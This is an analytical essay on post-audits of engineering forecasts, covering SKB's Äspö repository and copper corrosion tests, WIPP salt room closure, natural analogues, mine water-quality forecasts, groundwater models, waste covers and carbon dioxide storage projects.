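SKB built the Prototype Repository 450 metres underground at its Äspö laboratory. Six full-size copper canisters stood in vertical holes in the floor of a 64-metre tunnel, as they would in the Swedish and Finnish repositories. The inner section, with four canisters, started in 2001 and the outer section, with two, in 2003. Each heater started at 1,800 watts, and SKB reduced the power by about 30 watts a year to imitate the cooling of spent fuel.

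In December 2010, before breaking through the outer section's concrete plug, SKB sent the Swedish regulator a written forecast of what it would find. Workers then removed 900 tonnes of backfill, the mixture of clay and crushed rock that filled the tunnel, and took about 9,300 samples to measure density and water content. Svemar, Johannesson and colleagues (2016) report both the forecast and the findings in *Prototype Repository*.

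| Quantity | SKB's forecast | What SKB found |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage through the plug | Low | Too low to measure after 22 hours of testing |
| Saturation of the tunnel backfill | Full | Full |
| Dry density of the tunnel backfill | 1,750 kg/m³ on average | About 1,570 to 1,690 kg/m³ |
| Clay in hole 5 | Not fully saturated | Partly saturated, and very uneven |
| Clay in hole 6 | Nearly saturated around the canister | Wetter than in hole 5, but still only partly saturated |
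| Brittleness of the clay | Somewhat greater | Considerably greater, but acceptable in SKB's canister calculations |
| Heat damage to the walls of the holes | None | None visible |

Temperature also peaked at the level that earlier calculations had predicted. The hottest clay reached 93°C, and the rock beside the holes reached 54°C.

The clearest failure was the density of the backfill, which was 3 to 10 per cent too low. During installation, the crew had not measured this density directly but inferred it from a nuclear gauge and a penetrometer, which they could not use within about half a metre of the rock. Near the roof, the excavated backfill had a density below 1,000 kg/m³. The most likely explanation is therefore that the tunnel never matched its construction record, in which case even a perfect model of the backfill could have given the wrong answer.

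SKB requires this kind of backfill to have a density of at least 1,850 kg/m³ in a real repository. Soft backfill gives way when the clay below it swells. The top of the clay rose 153 millimetres in one hole and 176 in the other, and the clay above the canisters expanded more than SKB's current requirements allow. The result supported SKB's decision to use a stiffer backfill.

SKB deserves credit for putting its forecast in writing, but most of its correct predictions were easy to make. The company had more than seven years of sensor readings and the results of an earlier full-size test at Äspö, and "not fully saturated" covers a wide range of outcomes. SKB admitted in the forecast that it did not know why hole 6 was wetter than hole 5. Svemar and colleagues later attributed the uneven wetting to the rock, but the modellers still needed a description of the rock's individual fractures that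 would reproduce the pattern.

Some of the iron in the clay samples had also unexpectedly changed from its trivalent to its divalent form. This change requires a source of electrons, which the chemists could not identify. They found too few copper corrosion products for the canister to be the source. Earlier experiments at Äspö had not included this measurement, so the change could have gone unnoticed in them.

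### How the sensors fared

Of the 262 sensors in the clay and backfill of the outer section, 91 still worked when workers reached them. These included 47 of 65 pressure sensors from one manufacturer and 21 of 49 from another, but only 19 of the 140 humidity and suction sensors. Saturated clay disables many of the humidity and suction sensors, so their failure is a rough sign of wetting, although leaking housings ruined some of them. SKB also counted 255 failures among 363 sensors in the inner section, excluding some types of instrument.

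A working sensor can still give inaccurate readings. When engineers tested the recovered pressure sensors, they found that the straight-line formula they had used to convert signals into pressures was inaccurate. SKB reports that a curved calibration formula greatly improved the readings. Until then, anyone who adjusted a model to match those pressures was partly fitting it to an instrument error. The error might have gone unnoticed for the rest of the experiment if the sensors had not been excavated.

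### The inner section, opened after two decades

SKB has since dug up the inner section too. *Water content and density distribution in buffer and backfill* (Sandén and Dueck, 2025) gives the first results, from about 4,600 positions in each of the four holes.

| Hole | Water inflow before installation (litres a minute) | Heating ended | Clay in the lower part of the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 2019 | Saturated |
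| 2 | 0.002 | 2004 | Less saturated |
| 3 | 0.003 | 2015 | Saturated |
| 4 | 0.0007 | At dismantling | Less saturated |

The two holes with the highest inflow saturated, but the difference in inflow between holes 2 and 3 was tiny. Hole 2 also lost its heater after about three years, which should have helped the clay take up water.

A simple water balance greatly underestimates how long the clay takes to saturate. Based on the weight, density and initial moisture of the blocks, the clay in one hole needs roughly 2,000 litres of water. Hole 4 collected about 370 litres a year when it was empty, so it should have supplied enough in five or six years, and hole 2 should have taken only two years. About twenty years later, neither was fully saturated. Water enters a hole through a few fractures, then soaks slowly through clay that swells against them. Inflow can also change with time. In the outer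 section, the inflow to one hole fell from 0.0027 to 0.0005 litres a minute between 2000 and 2013, and SKB could measure none in the other. Swelling clay may have blocked the fractures, but work on a nearby tunnel had also disturbed the groundwater.

The operators of Onkalo and the Swedish repository can measure the inflow to each hole before filling it. These measurements seem good enough to tell very wet holes from very dry ones, but they seem to be a poor basis for predicting when the clay will saturate.

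Sandén and Dueck also found that the top blocks had swelled upwards and lost density in all four holes, as they had in the outer section. Tests of the clay's chemistry, permeability and swelling pressure were still to come. SKB took only 34 backfill samples above each hole because it no longer plans to use that backfill. Any twenty-year experiment risks testing a material that has since been dropped, because the designers do not wait for the result.

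### Room closure in New Mexico

The salt experiments at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant tested whether laboratory measurements could predict the behaviour of a full-size room. Room D was unheated and measured 5.5 metres wide, 5.5 metres high and 93 metres long. Miners excavated it in 1984, and instruments began recording within half an hour of the mining face passing them, which was important because salt moves fastest just after excavation.

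*Reinvestigation into Closure Predictions of Room D* (Reedlunn, 2016) compares the first published simulation of the room with its measured closure. The simulation was published in 1986, after the measurements had begun, but it was close to a blind prediction because it used a description of the rock layers and the salt that the project had agreed in 1983. The floor and roof had moved towards each other by 8.4 times the predicted distance after 50 days, and by 4.6 times after 500 days.

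The modellers first varied the properties of the salt, the other minerals and the clay seams within their known uncertainties, but the model still did not match the measurements. They then made the modelled salt 12.5 times less stiff, which matched the closure of another tunnel and gave reasonable results for Room D. Despite the fit, they rejected this solution because laboratory tests did not support such soft salt.

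In 1989 they made six changes to the model instead.

| Change | Support for it |
|---|---|
| A different measure of shear stress | Tests on hollow cylinders of salt from another site |
| Friction at the clay seams cut from 0.4 to 0.2 | Engineering judgement |
| More early creep in clean salt | New laboratory tests, with the value set at the upper edge of the data |
| Separate properties for salt containing clay | Tests showing that it creeps more, but with a key value set above all five data points |
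| Nearly all the clean salt reclassified as salt containing clay | The appearance of cores from two boreholes |
| Layers of anhydrite and polyhalite left out | A judgement that they were too thin or too far away to matter |

The two measures of shear stress differ by at most 15.5 per cent, but in such a model the rate of creep rises with roughly the fifth power of stress. Switching from one measure to the other could therefore double the rate by itself (1.155⁵ is about 2.05). Senseny, Munson and Fossum (1989), in *Advances in resolution of discrepancies between predicted and measured in situ WIPP*, considered it evident that the new measure represented the behaviour of salt.

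The revised model matched the vertical closure to within about 2 per cent. The modellers acknowledged that they had achieved this by treating friction as a "free parameter", and they underlined a statement that the match was better than could be expected given the remaining uncertainty.

### How much of the agreement came from fitting

Reedlunn's report describes how Sandia's analysts recreated the 1989 model with modern software. Treating most of the salt as clay-bearing raised the vertical closure by 81 per cent compared with a model made entirely of clean salt. Nearly half of the closure in the successful model therefore depended on weakly supported assumptions about the properties and extent of the clay-bearing salt. The omitted mineral layers also mattered, since putting them back reduced the closure by about 20 per cent.

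A quarter of a century after the apparent success, Reedlunn used the same basic model but set the salt properties using only new laboratory tests on cores from the site. The model again predicted too little vertical closure, by a factor of 3.1. Reedlunn's *Room Closure Predictions at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* gives a factor of 3.6 after 7.8 years once the simulated block of rock was large enough, and a factor of 4.9 for the rate of closure at that time.

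With the same changes, the 1989 model matched measurements from several other rooms and a shaft remarkably well, which suggests that the adjustments captured something beyond Room D. But all of these tests took place in the same salt over a few years, and one of the rooms was nearly identical to Room D until its heaters were turned on. The National Research Council also published a comparison in which measured closure began to exceed calculated closure as the roofs started to fail.

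Later laboratory work found that salt creeps more than expected at stresses below about 8 megapascals. Much of the salt around a room is under such low stress, so the old model underestimated movement over a large volume. Modellers added this behaviour and changed the measure of shear stress again. Averaged over three experiments, the new version overestimates the horizontal closure rate by 15 per cent and underestimates the vertical rate by 8 per cent at 5.7 years. It has better laboratory support than the 1989 version, although its developers already knew the measurements it had to match.

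The original error was probably harmless to the long-term safety case, since faster closure helps, but it raises more concern about the method. The adjusted inputs had apparently compensated for a process missing from the model, and they might not compensate for it in another salt formation or after 1,000 years.

### Copper in clay: the LOT dispute

Corrosion is much slower than the movement of salt, and it has caused a far more heated argument in Sweden. SKB expects oxygen trapped during installation to corrode the copper at first, and corrosion then to continue only as fast as sulphide reaches the metal. Some researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm dispute this, arguing that water can corrode copper without oxygen. If so, corrosion might not slow down as SKB expects.

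The Long Term Test of Buffer Material (LOT), at Äspö, provides some of the longest-running evidence. Each "parcel" is a heated copper tube surrounded by clay in a vertical borehole, with small copper plates called coupons in the clay. SKB recovered parcel A2 after about six years, and parcels S2 and A3 in 2019, after twenty years.

Svemar and colleagues report that the coupons in A2 lost less than 0.5 micrometres a year on average, judging by their weight. Electrical measurements on electrodes in the same parcel gave about 0.8. In the Prototype Repository, the corresponding rate was below 0.4 in 2010, after corrections for the method. These rates are close to the 0.5 micrometres a year that would corrode through a 50-millimetre wall in 100,000 years, so they are acceptable only if they fall.

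The evidence for a fall is mixed. In one hole of the Prototype Repository, the uncorrected rate rose to 1.3 micrometres a year in about 2005 and fell to 0.7 by the end of 2010. In another hole, the rate showed no obvious decrease. Svemar and colleagues suggest that the rate there had already decreased before the first measurement in 2004, more than two years after installation. This is plausible, but there are no earlier readings to confirm it.

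The amount of trapped air provides another check. A litre of air contains enough oxygen to turn about 2.2 grams of copper into cuprite, the main corrosion product on the electrodes. That much copper would cover a square metre to a thickness of 0.25 micrometres. The A2 coupons lost at most 3 micrometres on average over six years, and losing that much would take 12 litres of trapped air per square metre of copper. The calculation is inconclusive because microbes and minerals also consume oxygen, and nobody knows how much reached the metal.

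The 20-year parcels should have offered a better test. If trapped oxygen caused nearly all the corrosion, the copper should have lost about as much metal after 20 years as after six, whereas corrosion at a constant rate would have removed more than three times as much over the longer period. But a comparison this precise requires knowing the weight and surface of each piece at the start. SKB acknowledges that the copper parts in S2 and A3 were not intended or prepared for detailed corrosion analysis, and says it examined them as far as possible.

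Lindén (2021), in a critical review of the SKB report, makes the same point. LOT was designed to show how clay responds to heat, and nobody had characterised the copper plates beforehand. Environmental groups nevertheless took the results as a sign that copper corrodes faster than SKB assumes, while SKB attributed the corrosion to oxygen sealed in with the clay. The poor records of the plates' original surface weaken both readings, because a pit may be corrosion or an old manufacturing mark.

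The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Quality assurance review* (2021) examined how SKB had managed the work and analysed the corrosion, and found SKB's arrangements appropriate and up to modern standards. Strömberg, Egan and colleagues (2021) reviewed the corrosion results for the authority in *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s analys och rapportering av kopparkorrosionsresultat*. The authority had recommended approval of the repository in 2018 and did not withdraw its recommendation. The government approved the repository in January 2022.

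Good quality control makes it more likely that SKB reported the copper's condition correctly in 2019, but it cannot replace a measurement that nobody made in the 1990s. Weighing and photographing each piece before burial would have cost very little compared with twenty years of heating.

### Natural and archaeological analogues

Even a 20-year experiment covers only 0.02% of the first 100,000 years. Direct evidence from much longer periods comes only from analogues, which are old rocks, ores or man-made objects that have undergone processes expected in a repository.

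Cigar Lake, a uranium deposit in Saskatchewan, Canada, is one of the best-known natural analogues. SKB describes ore 1.3 billion years old, about 450 metres down in sandstone full of water. The ore is mainly uraninite, a uranium oxide similar to reactor fuel, and contains about 8 per cent uranium on average and up to 55 per cent in places. A halo of clay surrounds the ore, which remains extremely well preserved. The deposit resembles spent fuel in a clay buffer, although it has no copper canister and no tunnels.

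Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, says deposits like this "prove" that suitable rock can contain radioactive elements for up to billions of years. Norris, however, says in *Use of geochemical information from natural systems in safety case development* that analogues do not conclusively prove how a repository will perform, because conditions there may differ. The CNSC's claim is defensible if "can" means that this has happened at least once. But one deposit cannot show how likely containment is at a particular site, which a safety case needs to establish.

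The amount of uranium at Cigar Lake today does not by itself give a rate of loss, because there is no record of how much the deposit originally held. If it once held twice as much, it has lost half. Geologists can look for traces of any lost uranium in the surrounding rock, but water may have carried those away too.

Survival also biases the sample. Suppose 1,000 similar deposits formed and groundwater dissolved 990 of them. Geologists searching for rich ore would find only the other ten, all in good condition. They might conclude that such deposits nearly always last, when only 1 per cent did. The bias is hard to correct because a deposit that dissolved completely may leave nothing to count.

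Measuring iodine-129 can avoid part of the problem of unknown starting conditions. This radioactive isotope has a half-life of about 16 million years, so any that was present when the ore formed decayed long ago, but uranium keeps producing more through spontaneous fission. The amount in the ore today therefore depends almost entirely on how fast it forms, decays and escapes. The American Nuclear Society reports that the CNSC and the University of Ottawa measured iodine-129 in cores from Cigar Lake and compared the results with a model of diffusion. Iodine is one of the more mobile elements in nuclear waste, so this is a more demanding test than checking whether the uranium stayed in place.

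Analogues can also expose errors in a model. Radiation from the ore splits water and produces oxidants, which help uranium dissolve. SKB later returned to the Cigar Lake data, and a new model of this process significantly narrowed a discrepancy in the amount of oxidant. As with Room D, though, the modellers already knew about the discrepancy when they built the new model.

Natural analogues may be most useful for checking the list of processes in a safety case. A review by SKB found several natural examples of processes that analysts assume will occur in a repository. Survivorship bias matters less here, because one good example is enough to show that a process exists. An analogue can also reveal a process that the analysts left out.

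Archaeological objects cover less time, but their age and original shape are often known. In about AD 87, Roman soldiers leaving the fort at Inchtuthil in Scotland buried more than 800,000 iron nails in a pit. When archaeologists dug them up in the twentieth century, the outer nails had rusted into a solid crust that kept water and oxygen away from the inner ones, many of which were in excellent condition. The archaeologists could see how the crust had protected them because the whole hoard survived. Someone who saw only the best nails would greatly underestimate how fast iron rusts in the ground.

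## Post-audits of mines, groundwater models, waste covers and carbon dioxide stores

The fast closure of Room D showed that one model of salt was wrong, but one room cannot show whether engineers generally expect too little movement. Even an unbiased forecaster will be too optimistic about half the time. If 17 of 20 completed projects turn out worse than forecast, chance is a poor explanation, because an unbiased forecaster would do that badly in only about one in 800 sets of 20. Post-audits of many sites can therefore reveal systematic optimism. If one firm forecast all 20 with the same software, though, the optimism may be particular to that firm rather than common across the profession.

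The choice of sites can create such a pattern or hide it. Polluted sites attract investigators and sampling wells, so they have the fullest records, while a company asked for examples will probably offer its successes. In audits of mines in the United States, different ways of choosing sites have produced failure rates from 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

### Water pollution at 25 metal mines

US law requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a project that may significantly affect the environment. For a mine, the statement includes a forecast of water quality. Once mining exposes rock containing sulphide minerals to air, the rock can turn water acidic, and the acid dissolves toxic metals. The forecast therefore depends on tests of the rock, how water moves through the site, and how well liners, treatment and other protective measures will work.

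Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, believed that nobody had systematically checked these forecasts before. They identified 183 major metal mines that had operated since 1975, of which 137 had needed a federal environmental review. After 16 months of requests and library searches, they had documents for 71. They compared the forecasts for 25 of these with water samples, choosing the mines partly because their data were easy to obtain and partly for a mix of locations, metals, climates and mining methods.

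At 19 of the 25 mines, mining had raised pollutants in streams or groundwater above water quality standards. Pollutants also exceeded the standards at two more mines, but the water there may have been poor before mining began. Most impact statements contained two forecasts, one that left out the effects of protective measures and one that included them.

| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
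| Mines that exceeded standards because of mining | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Of these, mines with a forecast of low impact before protective measures | 4 of 15 | 2 of 13 |
| Of these, mines with a forecast of low impact after protective measures | 11 of 15 | 10 of 13 |

The forecasts that ignored protective measures were closer to what happened. Among the mines that exceeded the standards, only McLaughlin in California had a statement that correctly forecast problems even with the measures in place, and that statement wrongly rated the potential for acid drainage as low. Acid drainage developed at nine mines, and the statements for eight of them had rated the potential as low or given no information about it.

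Protective measures failed at 16 mines. At nine of these, a liner leaked, an embankment failed or mine waste spilled. The chemistry of the rock had been misjudged at 11 mines, for instance because the mixed samples tested did not represent the rock that would be mined. Water conditions had been misjudged at six, for example because dilution was overestimated or storms were underestimated. Some mines had more than one kind of failure.

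Kuipers and colleagues call poor testing of the rock the most identifiable root cause of failed predictions, although failures of protective measures were more common. The two causes may overlap, since a company that believes its rock is harmless has little reason to isolate it carefully. But many of the failures happened because the liner or embankment did not work as the forecast assumed, and a better chemical model could not have prevented those.

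### What the permit does to the forecasts

With a few exceptions, an agency could not approve a mine if its impact statement predicted unacceptable water quality, so nearly every statement predicted acceptable quality. Such a prediction can only be wrong if the water turns out worse than predicted, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about bias from the errors.

Suppose companies propose 100 mines, half of which would pollute, and the tests classify each kind correctly 80 per cent of the time. The agency approves the 50 mines that pass, and 10 of these pollute. The tests also wrongly reject 10 clean mines, but nobody builds them, so an auditor never sees those errors. Every error in the auditor's sample is therefore optimistic, even though the tests have no bias. The same applies to any safety case that a regulator accepts only if the predicted risk is low enough.

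This effect alone does not easily explain a failure rate of 76 per cent. For it to do so, the tests would have to be very poor at screening out polluting mines, or nearly all the proposed mines would have to be polluters. The difference between the two forecasts also indicates that the optimism came from giving too much credit to protective measures.

The 76 per cent figure is much less certain for other mines. If the 25 mines had been a random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 55 to 91 per cent. The sample was not random, and Kuipers and colleagues admit that mines with pollution generally have more data. To balance this, they deliberately included mines without notable problems. Even so, 72 per cent of the chosen mines had springs on the site or groundwater within about 15 metres of the surface, compared with 59 per cent of all 71. The rate for all 71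 mines would be 27 per cent if none of the other 46 had exceeded a standard, and 92 per cent if all of them had. Even 27 per cent would be a bad result for a set of forecasts that almost all predicted clean water.

### The industry's objections and two later audits

The environmental campaign group Earthworks published the audit, and the mining industry objected to both its origins and its content. *Mining report stirs industry buzz* (Ragsdale, 2007) quotes Laura Skaer of the Northwest Mining Association, who advised readers to "consider the source". She said that Kuipers and Maest earned much of their living as expert witnesses for opponents of mining, that some of the material was outdated, and that the study had not been peer reviewed and did not analyse permits or enforcement. Regulators and industry consultants had commented on drafts, but Kuipers and Maest concede that they could not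 get every example reviewed.

The funding is a good reason to check how the mines were chosen. It matters less for the measurements, many of which came from state agencies or later impact statements. Tom Crafford, an Alaskan official, made the more substantial point that regulators change permits when monitoring finds a problem, so a failed forecast does not necessarily mean that pollution continues. This defends the regulators but does not show that the forecasts were sound. Patty McGrath of the EPA called the study important and agreed that there were problems, but thought that newer impact statements were better.

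Northeastern Minnesotans for Wilderness' *Modern Mine Study* (2025) tests that claim on eight mines permitted since 1990. It reports that all eight had degraded the surface water downstream. Six had numerical forecasts that could be compared with monitoring data, and at all six the outcome was significantly worse than forecast.

This study also comes from a campaign group, which opposes copper mining near Minnesota's Boundary Waters, and Maest contributed to it too. The study excludes desert mines, which is reasonable for a comparison with wet Minnesota. But three of the four mines with no exceedances in the 2006 audit were in the Californian desert, so the study is evidence about mines in wetter places and cannot be used to estimate a national failure rate.

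Flambeau, a mine in Wisconsin, appears in both audits with different verdicts. The 2006 audit lists it among the mines where predictions of no exceedances in surface water proved correct, while the 2025 study includes it among the six whose outcomes were worse than forecast. The audits used different tests, and a stream can become more polluted than predicted without breaching a legal standard. Nearly two decades of further data may also have changed the result. A mine with a clean record while operating may still pollute later. According to the group's press release, *New report shows “modern” mines still pollute U.S. waters* (London, 2025), two of the three mines in closure had their worst effects on water after operations stopped. About half of the 25 mines in the 2006 audit were still operating.

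Earthworks also reports that forecasts were wrong at 11 of 12 modern mines in Montana. At least two of those mines, Beal Mountain and Zortman Landusky, were already among the 25, so this evidence is not entirely independent.

### Every coal permit in Pennsylvania

An auditor can avoid the problem of choosing sites by checking all of them. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Evaluation of Mining Permits Resulting in Acid Mine Drainage 1987-1996* (1999) covers all 1,699 coal mining permits the state issued from applications made in those ten years. A team of specialists started with 37 permits known to have led to discharges of polluted water after mining, and district offices added 13 possible cases. The team examined all 50 files and concluded that 17 permits, or 1 per cent of the 1,699, had led to long-term discharges that needed treatment.

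From 1977 to 1983, about 17 per cent of permits led to discharges that broke the limits. The rate fell from 14 per cent in 1983 to 3 per cent in 1984, when the state began to require scientific data on each site's potential to produce acid. The timing suggests that better forecasting helped, although inspectors had also become stricter and companies had begun to avoid risky sites.

Comparing 17 per cent with 1 per cent exaggerates the improvement. The team removed 33 permits from the later group after close examination, some because the discharge had improved or now qualified for an exemption, but nobody examined the earlier group in this way. It is fairer to use the 37 permits that the team started with, or 2.2 per cent of the later group, which still gives almost an eightfold fall. The earlier mines also had more time to develop a discharge before the study. The department warns that underground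 mines may take years to flood and that a mine without a visible discharge may still be polluting groundwater.

The department was reviewing its own work, though reviewers generally did not assess cases from their home offices. It was fairly candid about the failures. In 11 of the 17 cases the application had contained inadequate information, and in nine the official had misjudged the application by 1999 standards. In five, companies had not followed the mining plan properly. Six discharges were still unexpected even with current knowledge. Some cases fell into more than one group.

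The failure rates of 1 per cent and 76 per cent are compatible because they measure different failures at different kinds of mine. Pennsylvania counted lasting discharges that needed treatment after mining, mostly at surface coal mines. The 2006 audit by Kuipers and colleagues counted any breach of a standard that resulted from mining at large metal mines, which often use cyanide. Only Pennsylvania's rate has a complete list of permits as its denominator, and an auditor needs such a list to detect changes from one decade to the next.

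### Groundwater in Arizona

For groundwater models, a post-audit can separate errors in the model from errors in what people expected to happen to the aquifer. The Arizona forecast mentioned earlier is the clearest example. *Electrical-Analog Analysis of Ground-Water Depletion in Central Arizona* (Anderson, 1968) covered 3,500 square miles of farmland and desert where farmers were pumping far more water than natural recharge replaced. The water table had already fallen about 140 feet (43 metres) on average since 1923, and as much as 360 feet in one place.

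The model was an electrical circuit. Resistors represented how easily water moved through the ground, and capacitors represented how much water the ground stored. Drawing current from the circuit imitated pumping, and the resulting voltage change represented the change in water level. Anderson estimated the ground's properties largely from the performance of wells because there were too few proper aquifer tests. Anderson accepted the model when it closely matched the changes in water level from 1923 to 1964.

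Anderson forecast water levels for 1974 and 1984 on the explicit assumption that pumping would continue at the same rate and in the same places as in 1958 to 1964. Under that assumption, levels would fall by an average of about 100 feet between 1964 and 1984. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's assessment similarly assumes a constant drilling rate.

Leonard Konikow's audit, *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compares the forecast with measurements from 77 wells for 1965 to 1974. The predicted declines were too large by 73 feet (22 metres) on average. The errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres) across the wells, and the predicted changes correlated poorly with the measured ones.

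Much less water had been pumped than Anderson assumed, and Konikow found that this could account for the average error. The average squared error is the square of the mean error plus the square of the standard deviation, or 73² + 47² = 7,538 square feet. The mean contributes 5,329 of this, so correcting the total pumping could remove up to about 71 per cent of the squared error. The forecast for a typical well would still be wrong by some 47 feet.

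The remaining error was not largest where the pumping assumption was worst, as it should have been if wrong pumping had been the only problem. Konikow suggests that the model may have been too simple, because it treated a three-dimensional aquifer as flat and ignored subsidence (the sinking of the land). When an aquifer's clay layers compact, they squeeze out water that the model would not include. Hanson (1996), in *Postaudit of head and transmissivity estimates and ground-water flow models*, estimated that leaving out subsidence could cause errors of more than 40 feet in forecasts up to 2025 for Avra Valley, also in Arizona.

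The reason for the 73 feet matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the model in another valley, though it hardly mattered to a farmer deciding whether to drill a deeper well. An audit is most useful if it reports both the error of the original forecast and the error that remains after someone reruns the old model with the actual pumping.

### When errors cancel

A model of the Blue River basin in Nebraska shows why the second figure is needed. In 1965 its builders forecast how far water levels would fall by 1982. *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska* (1986) finds that they predicted too large a fall even though they assumed too little pumping. Using the actual pumping would have made the forecast less accurate. The model had probably underestimated both the water stored in the aquifer and the water that reached the wells from other sources. There was also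 some evidence that pumping had reduced streamflow by more than predicted.

Modellers calibrated a model of salty groundwater in a Colorado valley on a single year of data and used it to forecast the trend from 1971 to 1982. Measurements from February 1982 did not match the forecast. *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model* (1986) describes the corrections to the model, which included re-examining some of the input data and adding a missing process, the movement of salt through the unsaturated soil above the water table.

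The Arizona and Nebraska models both predicted a greater fall in water levels than occurred, so these audits do not show the one-sided optimism of the mine forecasts. That fits the idea that the need for a permit shapes forecasts, since approval of these models did not depend on predicting a high water table. But hydrologists have published few post-audits, and they have tended to choose places with good records and an old model worth revisiting, so the direction of the errors in a few basins is weak evidence about other basins.

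### How often the whole picture is wrong

A conceptual model is the modeller's basic picture of a site, including which layers carry water, where the water enters and which processes matter. The rest of the model depends on it. In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft defines a "surprise" as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model, and estimates from limited evidence that surprises occur in 20 to 30 per cent of model analyses.

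The estimate could be too high, because hydrologists are more likely to remember and describe a dramatic surprise than an uneventful project. It could also be too low, because surprises emerge only when someone collects new data, and a mistaken picture of a site can go unnoticed indefinitely if nobody drills another borehole.

Even a rough figure for how often conceptual models are wrong matters for the uncertainty bands in a safety case. Analysts usually produce a band by varying the inputs to one conceptual model. Suppose the band has a 95 per cent chance of containing the outcome if the model is right and a 50 per cent chance if it is wrong. If the model is wrong a quarter of the time, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 84 per cent. The band would then miss about one outcome in six instead of one in twenty, and narrowing the range of the inputs would make it miss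 more often.

Bredehoeft sees no ready remedy beyond collecting as much data as feasible, by several methods. Another approach is to develop competing conceptual models of the site from the start and look for measurements that would distinguish them. *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research* notes that geologists have received this advice for more than a century, but groundwater modellers rarely follow it.

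### Digging up waste covers

Engineers cover landfills and some radioactive waste with layers of soil, often including compacted clay, to keep rain out. A safety assessment must predict how much water will seep through, and for a clay barrier the most important input is the clay's hydraulic conductivity. Builders measure it when they finish the cover, and analysts have often assumed it stays close to the measured value for a long time.

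Benson, Albright and colleagues tested this assumption in *Engineered Covers for Waste Containment* (2011), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They dug up experimental covers less than ten years old in several American climates and compared the soil with samples from construction. Many soils had become more permeable, in extreme cases by a factor of thousands. The soils that were least permeable at the start changed most. The covers' conductivities had differed widely at first but became much more alike, mostly between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ metres a second.

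The covers became more permeable because the soil cracked when it dried or froze, and because roots and burrowing animals opened further channels. In an earlier study by Albright, Benson and colleagues (2006), the conductivity of a clay cover rose from about 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶ metres a second in four years, even in Georgia's humid climate. Small samples gave much lower values than tests on large blocks, because they tended to miss the cracks. An operator who checked such a cover only with narrow tube samples could wrongly conclude that it was still sound.

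If the top of the clay stays wet and water drains freely below it, water seeps through at a rate about equal to the clay's conductivity. A conductivity of 10⁻⁹ metres a second gives 32 millimetres a year, while 10⁻⁶ gives 32 metres a year, far more than the rainfall. At the higher value the clay no longer limits the seepage, which depends instead on how much rain runs off or returns to the air through plants. An assessment based on the original conductivity would rely on a limit that the cover had lost within four years.

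This is better evidence of a general bias than the mine audits provide, because the researchers chose the sites to cover a range of climates, not because the covers had failed. There is also a physical reason for the errors to go one way, since compaction leaves clay unusually tight, and weather and roots then loosen it. Covers with a plastic sheet above the clay are less vulnerable, because the sheet stops most of the water and helps to keep the clay from drying. The sheets that the researchers recovered were in good condition, but a few years of burial can hardly test predictions of how long they will last.

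### A legal test for carbon dioxide stores

Companies store carbon dioxide by injecting it into porous rock, usually at least 800 metres down, beneath a layer that should stop it from rising. Under European Directive 2009/31/EC, the operator remains responsible for a closed site until it can transfer responsibility to the state. The transfer requires checking earlier predictions against what happened, and all the available evidence must indicate that the gas will stay completely and permanently contained. At least 20 years must normally pass after closure, although the authority can shorten this period if it is convinced of containment sooner. The operator must also seal the site, remove the equipment and contribute to later costs, including at least 30 years of monitoring.

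To show that the gas is contained, the operator's report must demonstrate at least that the injected gas behaves as modelled, that there is no detectable leakage, and that the site is moving towards long-term stability. The directive does not define how closely the measurements must match the model.

The directive also does not require the operator to use the original model. If monitoring reveals a significant deviation, the operator has to recalibrate the model to fit the observations. Recalibration is sensible for managing the site, but it weakens the final test unless the authority compares each survey with the model as it stood before that survey. No store permitted under the directive can yet have completed the normal 20-year wait, so it is not known how strict the test will be in practice.

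### Sleipner, Snøhvit and In Salah

Three early projects show what deviations look like. All of them separated carbon dioxide from natural gas and put it back underground.

| Project | Prediction | Deviation | How the operator detected it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipner, North Sea, from 1996 | The gas would rise through thick sandstone and collect beneath the rock above | It spread out in nine layers, and the top one moved north faster than models predicted | Repeated seismic surveys, which map the gas with sound waves | Recalibrated the models and continued |
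| Snøhvit, Barents Sea, from 2008 | A deep sandstone would hold the project's gas for many years | Pressure rose towards the level that would fracture the rock | A pressure gauge in the well, then a seismic survey | Moved injection to a shallower formation in 2011 and later drilled a new well |
| In Salah, Algeria, 2004 to 2011 | The gas would stay in a thin sandstone without damaging the rock above | Injection opened fractures, and gas reached an old well unexpectedly early | Satellite radar, seismic surveys and checks at the old well | Sealed the old well, reduced the pressure and then stopped injection |

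At Snøhvit, salt crystals forming near the well caused some of the early rise in pressure. The operator fixed this with a chemical treatment, but the pressure kept rising. Hansen and colleagues (*Snøhvit*, 2013) attribute the continued rise to barriers within the sandstone, which ancient rivers had deposited in poorly connected channels. The conceptual model had overestimated how freely water could move away from the well. The sandstone received only about a million tonnes of gas before the operator moved to the other formation. The gas had not leaked, but the capacity prediction had failed within three years.

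More surprisingly, satellite radar at In Salah measured the ground rising by a few millimetres a year above the injection wells, although the gas was almost two kilometres down. Above one well the rise formed two parallel lobes, the pattern a vertical fracture produces when it opens. Ringrose and colleagues report in *The In Salah CO2 Storage Project* (2013) that the gas remained within the storage complex. The method worked well because the site is in a dry, bare desert and satellites had collected images before injection began, advantages that a store beneath the sea lacks.

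Sleipner comes closest to a trial of the European conformity test. In *Underground CO2 storage* (2015), Chadwick and Noy of the British Geological Survey compared the gas observed up to 2008 with three sets of models, which used only the information available in 1996, 2001 and 2006 respectively. Their measures included the area of the plume and the farthest distance the gas had travelled. The range of the 1996 models generally included what happened, but it was so wide that they considered it of marginal practical use. The 2001 range was much narrower, the 2006 range was somewhat narrower again, and the match with observations improved. They propose that regulators look for this convergence instead of a perfect fit.

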